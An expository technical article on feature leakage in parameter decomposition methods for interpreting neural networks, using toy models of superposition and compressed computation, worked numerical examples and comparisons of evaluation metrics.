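# Feature leakage between components in parameter decomposition of neural networks

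## What a parameter component is, and what it means for one to leak

Parameter decomposition is a group of methods for finding out how a trained neural network computes its output. The methods split the network's weights into pieces, called parameter components, and train each piece to carry out one identifiable part of the computation, called a mechanism. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. This knowledge may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single vector of weights implements it, and that one could delete those weights without changing the output on inputs where the fact plays no part.

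A component leaks when, in addition to the weights for its main feature, it contains weights that do part of the computation for another feature of the input. Labeling the component after its main feature is then partly wrong, and deleting it also damages the computation for the other feature.

### Weights, features and superposition

A layer of a network multiplies its input, a list of numbers called the activation vector, by a grid of weights called the weight matrix W. Many layers then apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of all the matrices in the network, strung together, form one long vector in parameter space. A parameter component is another vector in the same space, with one entry for every weight, although many of its entries may be zero.

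A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes with. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "is written in French". In the simplest picture, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than m features has to let their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading off one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. When few features are present at once, a nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove most of the interference.

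Braun and colleagues think of components as steps in the network's algorithm and of features as the properties of the input that trigger particular steps. In toy models, components and features often match one to one. When they do, it is natural to assign a component to the feature whose presence makes it necessary.

The simplest piece of a weight matrix is a rank-one matrix, the outer product u vᵀ of two vectors. Multiplying it by an activation vector x gives (v·x)u, a vector along u whose size depends on how much of x lies along v. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. A matrix of higher rank can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so a decomposition method needs a criterion for choosing among them.

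### What makes one decomposition better than another

The reason comes from the assumption that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. One can test whether a component is in use by ablating it (setting it to zero or scaling it down) and checking whether the output changes. On this basis, Braun and colleagues set three aims for a decomposition.

Faithfulness requires the components to sum to the original weights. This ties the decomposition to the network under study, because a different set of weights could produce the same behavior by other means. Minimality requires that as few components as possible be necessary on any one input, which pushes the components to specialize. Simplicity requires each component to contain as little machinery as possible, which in practice means having low rank and spanning few layers. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as a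 single component.

Faithfulness alone is a weak constraint, and Braun and colleagues give a counterexample that also satisfies minimality. It consists of specialist networks, each able to do one of the target network's tasks with weights unrelated to the target's, plus one last component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of all the specialists. The components sum exactly to the target's weights and a single specialist is enough on any input, but the specialists reveal nothing about how the target works. To exclude such cases, Braun and colleagues also require that the output stay the same when the unneeded components are ablated, partly or fully and in any combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement as a fourth aim, mechanistic faithfulness. It also rules out two components that cancel each other, so that removing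 both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it.

Four methods pursue these aims:

- Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from Braun and colleagues in January 2025, learns components that are each as large as the network and treats as active those with the largest estimated effect on the output.
- For Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one pieces of single matrices, called subcomponents, and trained a predictor of how far each one can be ablated on a given input.
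- AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues used in 2026 to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters, builds on SPD and adds ablations chosen to do as much harm as possible.
- Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, ties each rank-one component to a feature in the activations that it reads or writes, and the authors ran it on single matrices of language models as large as Qwen-3-8B.

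For each input, SPD and VPD predict every subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means that one can ablate the subcomponent freely on that input. The methods also differ in how strictly they require the components to sum to the weights. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder term to each matrix for whatever the subcomponents miss. ASPD, the method of Cao and colleagues, drops the loss on the parameters and requires the components to reproduce what the matrix does to the activations that actually occur, so its components need not sum to the weights. In the other three methods they do, at least up to a small training error.

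### A network whose mechanisms are known

To see whether a component leaks, one needs to know what it should have contained. The usual test case is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which the developers of APD and SPD both decomposed. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Here x is a list of feature values, most of them zero, and the model is trained to make its output x̂ reproduce x. The smallest version has five features and two hidden dimensions. W has two rows and five columns, so Wx turns five numbers into two. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, turns the two numbers back into five. Then b adds a constant to each, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In Braun and colleagues' data, each feature had a 5 percent chance of being present, with a value between 0 and 1. After training on data this sparse, the five columns of W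 typically point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

Column c of W, written w_c, is the direction of feature c. Z_c is the matrix with w_c in column c and zeros everywhere else. These five matrices are the accepted mechanisms of the model, and the argument for them is that they meet the three aims. They add up to W. When only feature c is present, replacing W with Z_c gives nearly the same output, because the interference at the other outputs is small enough for the ReLU to remove. And each Z_c has rank one, since it reads input c and writes along w_c. Braun and colleagues more modestly call the matrices reasonable candidates. Strictly, mechanism c also includes the c-th entry of b, but both teams leave the biases undivided and treat them as one component that is always on.

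W has rank two. The singular value decomposition, the standard way to split up a matrix, never returns more pieces than the rank, so it cannot find five mechanisms here. Parameter decomposition can find all five because it may use more components than the matrix has dimensions.

### A leak in numbers

The following numbers are an invented illustration, not the result of an experiment. Let every column of W have length one, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.31, 0.95), 72 degrees apart, and set every bias to −0.31, just enough to clear the interference between neighbours. With feature 2 alone in the input, at value 1, the model outputs 0.69 in position 2 and zero elsewhere. Now suppose that a decomposition method returns these components:

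P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂

P₂ = 0.7 Z₂

P₃ = Z₃, P₄ = Z₄, P₅ = Z₅

P₁ belongs to feature 1, but it contains three tenths of the mechanism for feature 2. Feature 2 is the secondary feature, meaning the feature whose computation has leaked. The five components sum to Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄ + Z₅, which is exactly W, so the faithfulness error is zero, as it is for the clean decomposition. It would be zero whatever fraction had leaked. More generally, moving any matrix from one component to another leaves the sum unchanged, so no check on the sum can detect this kind of leak.

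The leak does show in the rank of P₁. Its first column, (1, 0), and its second, about (0.09, 0.29), point in different directions, so P₁ is not the outer product of two vectors and has rank two. A method that allows only rank-one components could not have returned it.

P₁ and Z₁ give the same output on inputs with feature 1, so studying P₁ only on those inputs would not reveal the leak. But ablating P₁ to remove feature 1 also shrinks the hidden vector for feature 2 to 0.7 of its length. Because the model applies W twice, the signal at output 2 then drops from 1 to 0.49 before the bias, and the output falls from 0.69 to 0.18. A 30 percent leak in the weights therefore removes about three quarters of feature 2's output.

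The leak worsens both minimality and simplicity. If each of the five features appears alone equally often, the clean decomposition needs one component per input, while the leaky one needs 1.2 on average, because feature 2 needs both P₁ and P₂. The average total rank of the components used per input rises from 1 to 1.6. These penalties are modest, though, and training will still produce the leak if it improves another part of the score.

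Braun and colleagues suspected something like this in the real toy model. In the version with five features, the columns of the best-matching components were about a tenth too short. The components still summed to W, so the missing weight had to be in other components. They speculated that training rewarded the components for reproducing the interference noise in the model's output, so that each picked up small amounts of several mechanisms. They did not test this separately.

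### Three faults that look alike

The earliest explicit report of leakage comes from the same paper, in a larger toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues ablated half of the components at random but spared those assigned to the features present in the input. If each component computed only its own feature's function, the output should barely change, and in most runs the error did stay low. But the errors formed two clusters, which Braun and colleagues attributed to some components that "partially represent secondary input feature computations". The error jumped when such a component was removed and its secondary feature was present. They also tried removing the responsible components on purpose. This again produced two clusters, as one would expect if a leaky component that remains can compute part of the missing function. In a two-layer version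 of the network, more of the components represented two features.

"Partially represents" can refer to three different faults. In leakage proper, the component contains weights that belong to another feature's mechanism. In false marking, the method marks the component as needed on inputs that do not need it, though its weights may contain nothing from another feature's mechanism. In spreading, several components each hold a share of one mechanism. The toy model shows how these faults can occur separately. All four decompositions in the table sum to W.

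| Components for features 1 and 2 | Foreign weights in P₁ | P₁ marked as needed for feature 2 alone | Z₂ spread over several components |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂; P₂ = 0.7 Z₂ | yes | yes, correctly | yes |
| P₁ = Z₁ + Z₂; P₂ = 0 | yes | yes, correctly | no |
| P₁ = Z₁; two further components, 0.3 Z₂ and 0.7 Z₂ | no | no | yes |
| P₁ = Z₁; P₂ = Z₂; a faulty importance predictor | no | yes, wrongly | no |

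Ablating P₁ can show whether it was correctly marked for feature 2. If the output for feature 2 changes, the mark is correct and the problem is in the weights. If the output stays the same, the predictor is wrong and the weights may be fine.

Spreading also differs from feature splitting, in which a method breaks one mechanism into narrower components that each respond to a subset of the inputs. In spreading, the pieces 0.3 Z₂ and 0.7 Z₂ respond to exactly the same inputs. Spreading is not always a mistake in SPD and VPD, because a mechanism of rank two needs at least two subcomponents. These are meant to be grouped afterwards into one parameter component.

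This distinction affects how to read researchers' claims about their methods. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues cite the secondary features in APD's components and add that "SPD's masks do not have this issue". A mask is the factor by which SPD scales a subcomponent on a given input, and it is derived from the subcomponent's causal importance. Clean masks are evidence against false marking, but the complaint about APD concerned the effect of removing a component, which depends on its weights. The paper separately shows that the subcomponents' weights closely match the target network. It also reports that when the penalty on the importance values was too weak, a single input feature switched on many subcomponents of one weight matrix. The importance values alone don't show whether those subcomponents shared a mechanism, mixed several mechanisms, or were wrongly marked.

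Reducing one fault can also increase another. Braun and colleagues first let APD use an average of 1.28 components per input, on data with an average of one active feature per input, and it spread the computation of some features over several components. When they lowered the average number of components to 1, APD spread features less, but more components contained the whole computation of two features. In the two-layer network, they eliminated these two-feature components and nearly all the spreading by limiting components to rank one in each layer.

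Their explanation was that two complete computations do not fit into a rank-one matrix. That is true of Z₁ + Z₂, whose columns point in different directions, but not in general. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the VPD paper that mechanisms used on separate inputs can sometimes sum to a rank-one matrix. They saw signs of this in some of their decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed strongly along its reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly against it.

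## Deciding which mixtures are faults

A component can affect many features without being leaky. Some mechanisms serve every feature a network represents, and splitting them by feature would misdescribe the network. Calling a mixture a fault therefore requires a reason to think its parts belong in separate components. The most explicit reason in the literature is based on a count of bits.

### The cost of a description

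Braun and colleagues derive their aims from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Suppose one has to report, for each input, which components the network used and how strongly. One could send a number for every component, but most of the numbers would be zero. It is shorter to list only the components that fire, meaning those that affect the output on that input. If there are C components in total, naming one of them takes log₂(C) bits. Stating its strength takes α (alpha) bits, where α is the precision one wants. A component of rank two consists of two rank-one pieces, so it needs two strengths but only one name. In general, each firing of a component costs

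α × rank + log₂(C) bits,

where the rank is summed over all the matrices that the component spans. The log₂(C) term charges for the number of active components, which is the aim of minimality, and the α term charges for their rank, which is the aim of simplicity.

Suppose C = 1024, so that a name takes 10 bits, and α = 8. Sending a strength for every component would take 8,192 bits per input. Suppose also that two rank-one pieces each fire on 10 percent of inputs. As separate components, each takes 18 bits per firing, so together they use an average of 2 × 0.1 × 18 = 3.6 bits per input. Merged into one component of rank two, they take 26 bits on every input where at least one fires. This averages 5.2 bits per input if they never fire together, since the merged component is then active on 20 percent of inputs, and 2.6 bits if they always do, since it is then active on 10 percent. The averages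 for separate and merged components are equal when at least one piece fires on 3.6/26 = 13.8 percent of inputs, which means that both fire on 20 − 13.8 = 6.2 percent. Merging therefore saves bits when the pieces fire together on more than about 6.2 percent of inputs, or about 62 percent of the inputs where each one fires.

One mechanism firing only when another does is not enough to justify merging them. Suppose one mechanism fires on all French text, 10 percent of the inputs, and another fires only on French poetry, 1 percent of the inputs. Separately they take 0.11 × 18 = 1.98 bits per input, and merged they take 2.6, because on most French inputs the merged component would include poetry weights that the input does not need.

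Whether a mixture is a fault depends on α. For two pieces that fire equally often, merging is worthwhile when the shared fraction of their firings exceeds 2α/(2α + log₂(C)). With C = 1024, this threshold is 17 percent at α = 1, 62 percent at α = 8 and 86 percent at α = 32. At α = 0 everything merges, and the decomposition is the original network. As α grows without limit, only pieces that never fire separately are worth merging. Braun and colleagues accordingly describe α as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition, and neither the network nor the data determines its right value.

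One also cannot set α directly during training. The number of active components and their rank change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient, and APD and SPD minimize smoother substitutes instead. APD penalizes a quantity that tends to fall with rank, and SPD penalizes causal importance. Bushnaq and colleagues had not yet built the later step that merges SPD's rank-one pieces, but in their toy models they could see which pieces belonged together.

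### Which verdicts depend on α

For many mixtures the choice of α hardly matters. In the toy model of superposition, each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, so any two occur together on 0.25 percent of inputs, only a twentieth of the inputs on which each occurs. A component equal to Z₁ + Z₂ would shorten the description only if α were below about a quarter of a bit (again with C = 1024). That is too little precision to be useful, so one can safely call this component a fault.

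The partial leak from the invented example, P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂ and P₂ = 0.7 Z₂, is a fault at every value of α. P₁ must fire whenever either feature is present, as in a full merger, and P₂ must also fire for feature 2. Moving the rest of Z₂ into P₁ would remove the penalty for P₂, so the leaky decomposition always has a higher penalty than the full merger. Depending on α, the decomposition with the lowest penalty either fully separates the two mechanisms or fully merges them. This assumes that the leaked part is large enough to matter to the output, since otherwise P₁ need not fire for feature 2.

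The verdict depends on α for pieces that fire together often but not always. Two people who choose different values can disagree about whether a component is contaminated without disagreeing about the network. The verdict also depends on the training data, because the frequencies come from it. If two features always occur together there, the shortest description merges their mechanisms, and later tests on inputs that separate the features will show that the component does two jobs.

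The formula also gives no reason to separate two unrelated mechanisms that happen to add up to a rank-one matrix, because the merged component takes 18 bits per firing, the same as each mechanism alone. VPD adds a penalty on how often a subcomponent fires, partly to deal with this case.

### A block that every feature needs

Bushnaq and colleagues built a small test case for a legitimate shared mechanism. They took the toy model with five features and two hidden dimensions and inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the two halves:

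x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b).

Here I is a 2 × 2 matrix that every feature's signal must pass through. W should still split into five components, one per feature, but I should be a single rank-two block that the network uses on every input. In SPD, this block should appear as two rank-one pieces that are always active together.

SPD returned five pieces of noticeable size for W and two for the identity matrix I. In the version with 40 features and ten hidden dimensions, it likewise returned ten pieces for I, not 40. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model.

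The experiment tested for feature splitting. Some other interpretability methods approximate a layer with a large set of units, few of which are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a method can always find more specialized units when given a larger set, even if the layer only applies one linear map. Parameter decomposition prevents this by requiring the pieces to sum to the weights.

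In the invented example with a pentagon of unit-length columns, the matrix w₁w₁ᵀ passes the direction of feature 1 through unchanged, so it could replace the identity whenever feature 1 is present alone. The same holds for the other four features. But the five matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity, so each must be scaled by 0.4 to make them add up to I. The piece for feature 1 then carries only 40 percent of feature 1's signal. The other four pieces supply the remaining 60 percent, so they cannot be ablated. The network therefore needs all five pieces on every input, although a decomposition into two pieces would be enough.

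Ablating either of the two pieces of I damages several features at once, as does ablating a leaky component, so counting the damaged features cannot distinguish the two cases. Unlike Z₁ + Z₂, the pieces of I are needed together on practically every input, and no split by feature would let one switch any of them off. Merging them into one component shortens the description by one name, whatever the value of α. The direction of each piece is also arbitrary, because any two perpendicular directions give two rank-one matrices that add up to I, so an interpreter should label the block and not its pieces.

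Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the same trick on networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. One could insert an identity matrix into a language model and check whether the decomposition recovers it as a single high-rank component.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The two methods give different results for a shared block in the larger toy network. Braun and colleagues first reported secondary features in this network, and they call its task compressed computation because the network has to compute more functions than it has neurons.

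The input is a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each of which is nonzero with a probability of 1 percent. A fixed matrix assigns each input a random direction of length one in a space of 1,000 dimensions, called the residual stream. A matrix W_in reads from the stream into 50 neurons, each neuron applies a ReLU, and a matrix W_out writes the results back, adding them to what the stream already contains. The network then reads its 100 outputs along the same 100 directions. Braun and colleagues trained it to output

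yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each input i. The stream already carries xᵢ, so the neurons only have to supply the ReLU.

An obvious solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50 functions. The trained network had a lower error than this solution and treated all 100 inputs about equally. It used several neurons for each function and shared each neuron among functions. Its answers were imprecise. For one input set to 1, it output about 1.6 instead of the correct value of 2.

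APD and SPD both split W_in into 100 parts, one for each input, but they split W_out differently. In the APD result, each of the roughly 100 components includes its own part of W_out, which writes the result for one feature. SPD split W_out into 50 pieces that did not correspond to individual features, and a single active input made many of them necessary at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the pieces were all parts of a single rank-50 component, which copies the state of the neurons into the residual stream much as the identity matrix copies the hidden vector. Before running SPD, they had thought either answer was possible.

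If SPD's answer is right, each of APD's output parts is an arbitrary fragment of a shared block, which would explain why removing one harms other features. If APD's answer is right, SPD has merged 100 separate mechanisms.

The SPD-style decomposition takes more bits here. Suppose one input is active, with C = 1024 and α = 8. An APD-style component has rank one in each of the two matrices and takes 2 × 8 + 10 = 26 bits. In the SPD style, the piece of W_in takes 18 bits and the block takes 50 × 8 + 10 = 410, for a total of 428. But the comparison is valid only if both decompositions are faithful and their inactive components can be ablated. The five shrunken pieces of the identity matrix would also have a low bit count if we counted only the piece for the active feature.

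Bushnaq and colleagues give several reasons for calling the APD result an error. They attribute it to a poor choice of how many components APD keeps active, and they note that APD's components contain secondary features that their own masks do not show. They also report that SPD's pieces more closely match how the original network uses its neurons, with less shrinkage, and that the SPD result agrees better with a then-unpublished mathematical theory of how networks compute in superposition.

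Both teams measured a neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly it reads the input by how strongly it writes the output. Braun and colleagues took both strengths from a single APD component. Bushnaq and colleagues took the reading strength from a single piece of W_in but the writing strength from all the pieces of W_out added together. A close match between the two teams' results on neuron use therefore supports Bushnaq and colleagues' split of W_in but provides almost no evidence about how W_out divides.

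Their experiments with the penalty on causal importance are more informative. With too heavy a penalty, SPD also split W_out into about one piece per feature. Many of these pieces still had some importance for other features, their importance for their own features fell far below 1, and the masked network reproduced the original output poorly. The remaining importance for other features is better evidence than the high error, because 100 separate mechanisms should not depend on one another. Too heavy a penalty would raise the error whatever the structure of W_out.

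Whether W_out should be split or kept as a single block depends largely on what one counts as the output. One can always cut W_out into 100 pieces that each write to only one output and together have the same effect on the outputs as W_out. When one feature is present, its piece alone produces the same value at that feature's output as the full matrix. The piece leaves out what the full matrix writes to the other 99 outputs, which is unavoidable when the network has only 50 neurons for 100 functions. Braun and colleagues expected a good component to filter out this interference. Using 100 pieces is defensible if one treats the interference as noise. If the decomposition has to reproduce it, the other pieces are needed too, and the case for a single block is strong.

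### What the network was really trained to do

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that part of this apparent noise belonged to the task. An earlier version was available in 2025, and the SPD paper refers to it in a footnote.

Their argument starts from the random directions in the residual stream. These are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, and the typical overlap between two of them in 1,000 dimensions is about 0.03. Reading the stream along direction i therefore returns xᵢ plus a little of every other active input. Let G be the table of overlaps between all pairs of directions. What the stream carries to the output is then Gx and not x. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to make up the difference:

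ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − G.

Because M mixes the inputs, the neurons' correct contribution to output i includes Mᵢⱼxⱼ when input j is active, even if input i is inactive.

Bhagat and colleagues built an equivalent network without a residual stream, trained it on ReLU(x) + Mx, and varied M. Their baseline was the solution that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored function has an expected squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 0.0833. With M set to zero, the trained network did no better than this on sparse inputs. The error was lower when M was kept as in the original network or replaced with random numbers. It fell further as they made the random numbers larger, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03, and rose again well beyond that. To check whether M only helps training find a good solution, they also took a network trained with M and continued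 training it without M. The error immediately returned to the baseline.

The weights fit this explanation. The neurons read and write mostly within the 50 dimensions in which M has its largest eigenvalues. These are roughly the directions along which M adds to the input rather than subtracting from it. So the network seems to reduce its error by computing the mixing term along with a rough version of the ReLUs, rather than by computing 100 separate functions with 50 neurons.

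The evidence has two gaps. First, the baseline of 0.0833 is exact only when M is zero, and Bhagat and colleagues did not work out the best simple solution for labels with mixing. Second, they did not fully explain the trained network. Weights they constructed from M alone beat the baseline, but by less than the trained weights did, and were less sparse. Neither gap affects the experiments with M set to zero, which are enough to show that the advantage comes from the mixing.

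This changes what we can conclude about a decomposition from this network. Splitting W_in into 100 parts is still justified, for the same reason as splitting out the columns Z_c in the toy model, because the weights that read input i are used only when input i is active, whatever the neurons go on to compute. The standard for W_out is no longer justified. Both teams started from the task "100 separate ReLUs" and asked which components carry it out, but training also rewarded the network for writing each input to the outputs of the others. Weights that connect feature 3 to output 7 may seem not to belong in a component labeled "feature 3", yet they may be needed to match the training labels. This counts against dividing W_out by output and in favor of SPD's single block. It also weakens SPD's appeal to theory, since the theory concerns computation in superposition, which this network probably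 does not perform.

The ablation results from the first APD paper are still informative because they compare the output after ablation with the network's own output. It is unclear whether this network has a clean alternative with 100 separate output parts.

### A replacement

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the training so that the network would do what its designers had intended. They removed the residual stream's contribution to the output, which sets M to zero, and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power weights large errors much more heavily, so ignoring half of the functions leads to a high loss. Their network still learned only 50 of the 100 functions with the squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power. The best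 solution they tested that does not share neurons had a loss about 26 times as high as the network's.

How this network works has also been partly described. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. Moving the activity caused by one feature onto the neurons of another feature with a set of the same size always switched the output to that other feature. A simplified network with the same sets and only three adjustable numbers had a loss only 13 percent higher than the trained network's. That remaining difference has not been explained.

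This gives researchers a much better standard for the input matrix, since they know which neurons each feature should reach. The output matrix remains harder to judge, because it can be described in two ways. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that it is almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix of this shape can have. Described this way, it is one operation on all 50 neurons, like SPD's block. But because the sets of neurons overlap little, it also resembles the input matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature from the same neurons that encode it. Described this way, it is 100 separate readers, as in the APD result. The labels in this network no longer require any mixing, so whatever reaches the wrong outputs is interference, and the choice between the two descriptions depends on how much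 of that interference a decomposition has to reproduce. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to run parameter decomposition methods on the network but have not yet reported results.

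## Measuring leakage when the true mechanisms are known

When a toy model has agreed mechanisms, researchers can compare a decomposition with the right answer. They have done this by comparing weights, by comparing how neurons take part in each computation, and by removing components to see which computations fail. They designed most of these tests to check whether a decomposition had recovered the mechanisms at all, and a decomposition with severe leakage can score perfectly on several of them.

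### Comparing columns

For the toy model of superposition, Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the same column of the components. A clean component for feature j should contain column j, w_j, and nothing else. Let p_cj be column j of component P_c. The first score is the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = average over j of [ max over c of (p_cj · w_j) / (|p_cj| |w_j|) ]

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, which is 1 if they point the same way, whatever their lengths. For each feature, one finds the component whose column points most nearly in the right direction, and then averages these best cosines over all features. The second score, the mean L2 ratio, compares lengths:

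ML2R = average over j of |p_mj| / |w_j|

Here m is the component with the highest cosine similarity for column j. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated the same two scores for SPD. They also scored W in the model versions with an identity matrix in the middle, on which APD had failed.

| Model | APD: MMCS | APD: ML2R | SPD: MMCS | SPD: ML2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
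| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | – | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, and 0.996 to about 5. APD therefore found nearly the right directions, but its columns were 7 to 11 percent too short. SPD's columns had the right direction to three decimal places, and their average length was off by at most 3 percent. Braun and colleagues describe APD's training on the small model as very brittle, and to get their result they had to change how they estimated each component's effect, a change that did not help in other models.

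In the running example, the invented network whose five columns form a regular pentagon, P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂ and P₂ = 0.7 Z₂. Column 2 points along w₂ in both components, so MMCS is 1 despite the leakage. The two components tie for the best match. If the tie goes to P₂, the length ratio for column 2 is 0.7 and ML2R is (1 + 0.7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.94. If it goes to P₁, the ratio is 0.3 and ML2R is 0.86.

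The next table gives the scores for this decomposition and five others, each of which sums to W. The last column shows the off-target share of P₁, a simple measure added here for illustration. This share is the sum of the squared lengths of the columns of P₁ that do not belong to feature 1, divided by the same sum over all columns of P₁. In the running example, it is 0.09/1.09, or about 8 percent.

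| Decomposition | MMCS | ML2R | Off-target share of P₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: every P_c = Z_c | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial leak: P₁ = Z₁ + 0.3 Z₂; P₂ = 0.7 Z₂ | 1 | 0.94 or 0.86 | 8% |
| Spreading: P₁ = Z₁; two further components, 0.3 Z₂ and 0.7 Z₂ | 1 | 0.94 or 0.86 | 0% |
| Full merger: P₁ = Z₁ + Z₂; P₂ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| No decomposition: P₁ = W; all others 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Balanced leak (explained below) | 1 | 1 | 6% |

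The fifth row shows that both scores would be perfect if a method returned the whole network as a single component. Both formulas use only column j of the component that matches feature j, so its other columns can contain anything. A full merger of two mechanisms scores better than a partial leak because it leaves no column too short.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, wanted to extract only the mechanisms that a network uses on chosen inputs. To show what can go wrong, they ran SPD on the five-feature model with the identity matrix, using data in which only feature 2 appeared. In the component that SPD found for W, the weights that read feature 2 were right, but the weights that read the other features took arbitrary values because no input used them. Scoring only the match for feature 2 would not have revealed the arbitrary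 weights. When they added ordinary data and a catch-all component for everything else, they recovered a single component similar to the one from a full decomposition.

ML2R responds to a partial leak, but it gives the same value for spreading, where the missing part of column 2 sits in its own component. We can therefore infer from a low ratio that part of a column is elsewhere, but not where it is. ML2R is also an average, so a column that is 30 percent too short cancels out one that is 30 percent too long.

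Rank-one components cannot fully merge in this model, because a rank-one matrix cannot hold Z₁ + Z₂, but they can still contain foreign weights. In the pentagon, a weighted sum of the directions of the four features other than feature 2 cancels, since 0.26 w₁ + 0.26 w₃ + 0.10 w₄ + 0.10 w₅ is zero up to rounding. Starting from the clean decomposition, one can therefore add each term to column 2 of the matching component (0.26 w₁ to P₁, 0.26 w₃ to P₃, and so on). Each component keeps rank one because it gains only a multiple of its own direction. The sum is still W and both scores are still 1, but P₁, P₃, P₄ and P₅ now all respond to feature 2. Ablating P₁ removes one of the added terms, so the others no longer cancel. With feature 2 alone in the input, the output for feature 2 then falls from 0.69 to 0.60, and the output for feature 3 is 0.21 even though feature 3 is absent.

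This case is contrived, and SPD's training works against it because the random ablations would expose the imbalance, but SPD's near-perfect scores do not rule it out. The individual components that Bushnaq and colleagues plotted for the five-feature model are better evidence. Of the 20 subcomponents available to SPD, only five had a noticeable size, and each of these matched one column of W.

The off-target share would catch every leak in the table, but it assumes that each column belongs to a single feature, so it would count a legitimate shared block, such as the inserted identity matrix, as a large leak. It also measures the size of the foreign weights, which can be a poor guide to the damage they do. In the running example, the off-target share is 8 percent, but ablating P₁ removes three quarters of feature 2's output.

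### Where the missing tenth of each column could be

An ML2R of 0.893 is a sign of leakage if Braun and colleagues are right that the missing weight went into other features' components. They suspect that a trade-off between reproducing the output and keeping components simple forced the method to put the weight there.

A rough estimate of this leakage assumes that all the columns have equal length and that the missing 10.7 percent of each one lies in the components of other features. If each column's missing part is split evenly among the four other components, the off-target share of every component is about 0.4 percent. If it all goes to one other component, and each component receives one such part, the share is about 1.4 percent. The effects of ablation are larger than these shares. In the invented pentagon, ablating a component that holds 10.7 percent of Z₂ reduces feature 2's output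 by 29 percent. With an even split, ablating any one of the other components reduces it by 8 percent.

The conjecture is less secure for the model with 40 features. Braun and colleagues gave APD 50 components for this model and expected ten to go unused. The missing 6.5 percent could be in these spare components, which would be spreading without leakage. ML2R cannot distinguish this from leakage, but examining the other columns of each component could.

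SPD's ratio of 1.031 means that its best-matching columns are about 3 percent too long on average. If the components still sum exactly to W, other components must contain small negative amounts of the same columns. But SPD only trains the sum to be close to W, so the excess may instead be an error in the sum.

### Comparing how the neurons are used

The compressed-computation network needs a different comparison, because its functions share neurons. Both teams compared neuron contributions, the products of reading and writing strength. If e_i is the direction of feature i in the residual stream, the contributions in the target network are

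(e_iᵀ W_out) ⊙ (W_in e_i)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, with one entry for each of the 50 neurons. The list on the right contains the reading strengths for feature i, and the list on the left contains the writing strengths for output i. For the decomposition, Braun and colleagues used the same product within each component and took the maximum:

max over k of [ (e_iᵀ W_out,k) ⊙ (W_in,k e_i) ]

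For each input feature, they found a component that used the same neurons as the target network, though with smaller values.

Taking the maximum over components hides leakage. Suppose the component for feature a also holds 30 percent of the weights for feature b in both matrices, and the component for feature b holds the other 70 percent. For function b, b's own component then produces 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the original contribution, and a's component produces 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent. The formula omits the remaining 42 percent, which comes from combinations in which one component reads the feature and the other writes the result. The maximum keeps the 49 percent and discards the 9 percent, so the leak appears only as a shortfall in the plot for feature b, where it looks like any other shrinkage. The plot for feature a looks normal. If a's component held all of b's weights, both plots would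 match the target perfectly.

As written, the formula takes the maximum separately for each neuron. The plot for one feature could therefore combine neuron 5 from one component with neuron 12 from another, which would also hide spreading.

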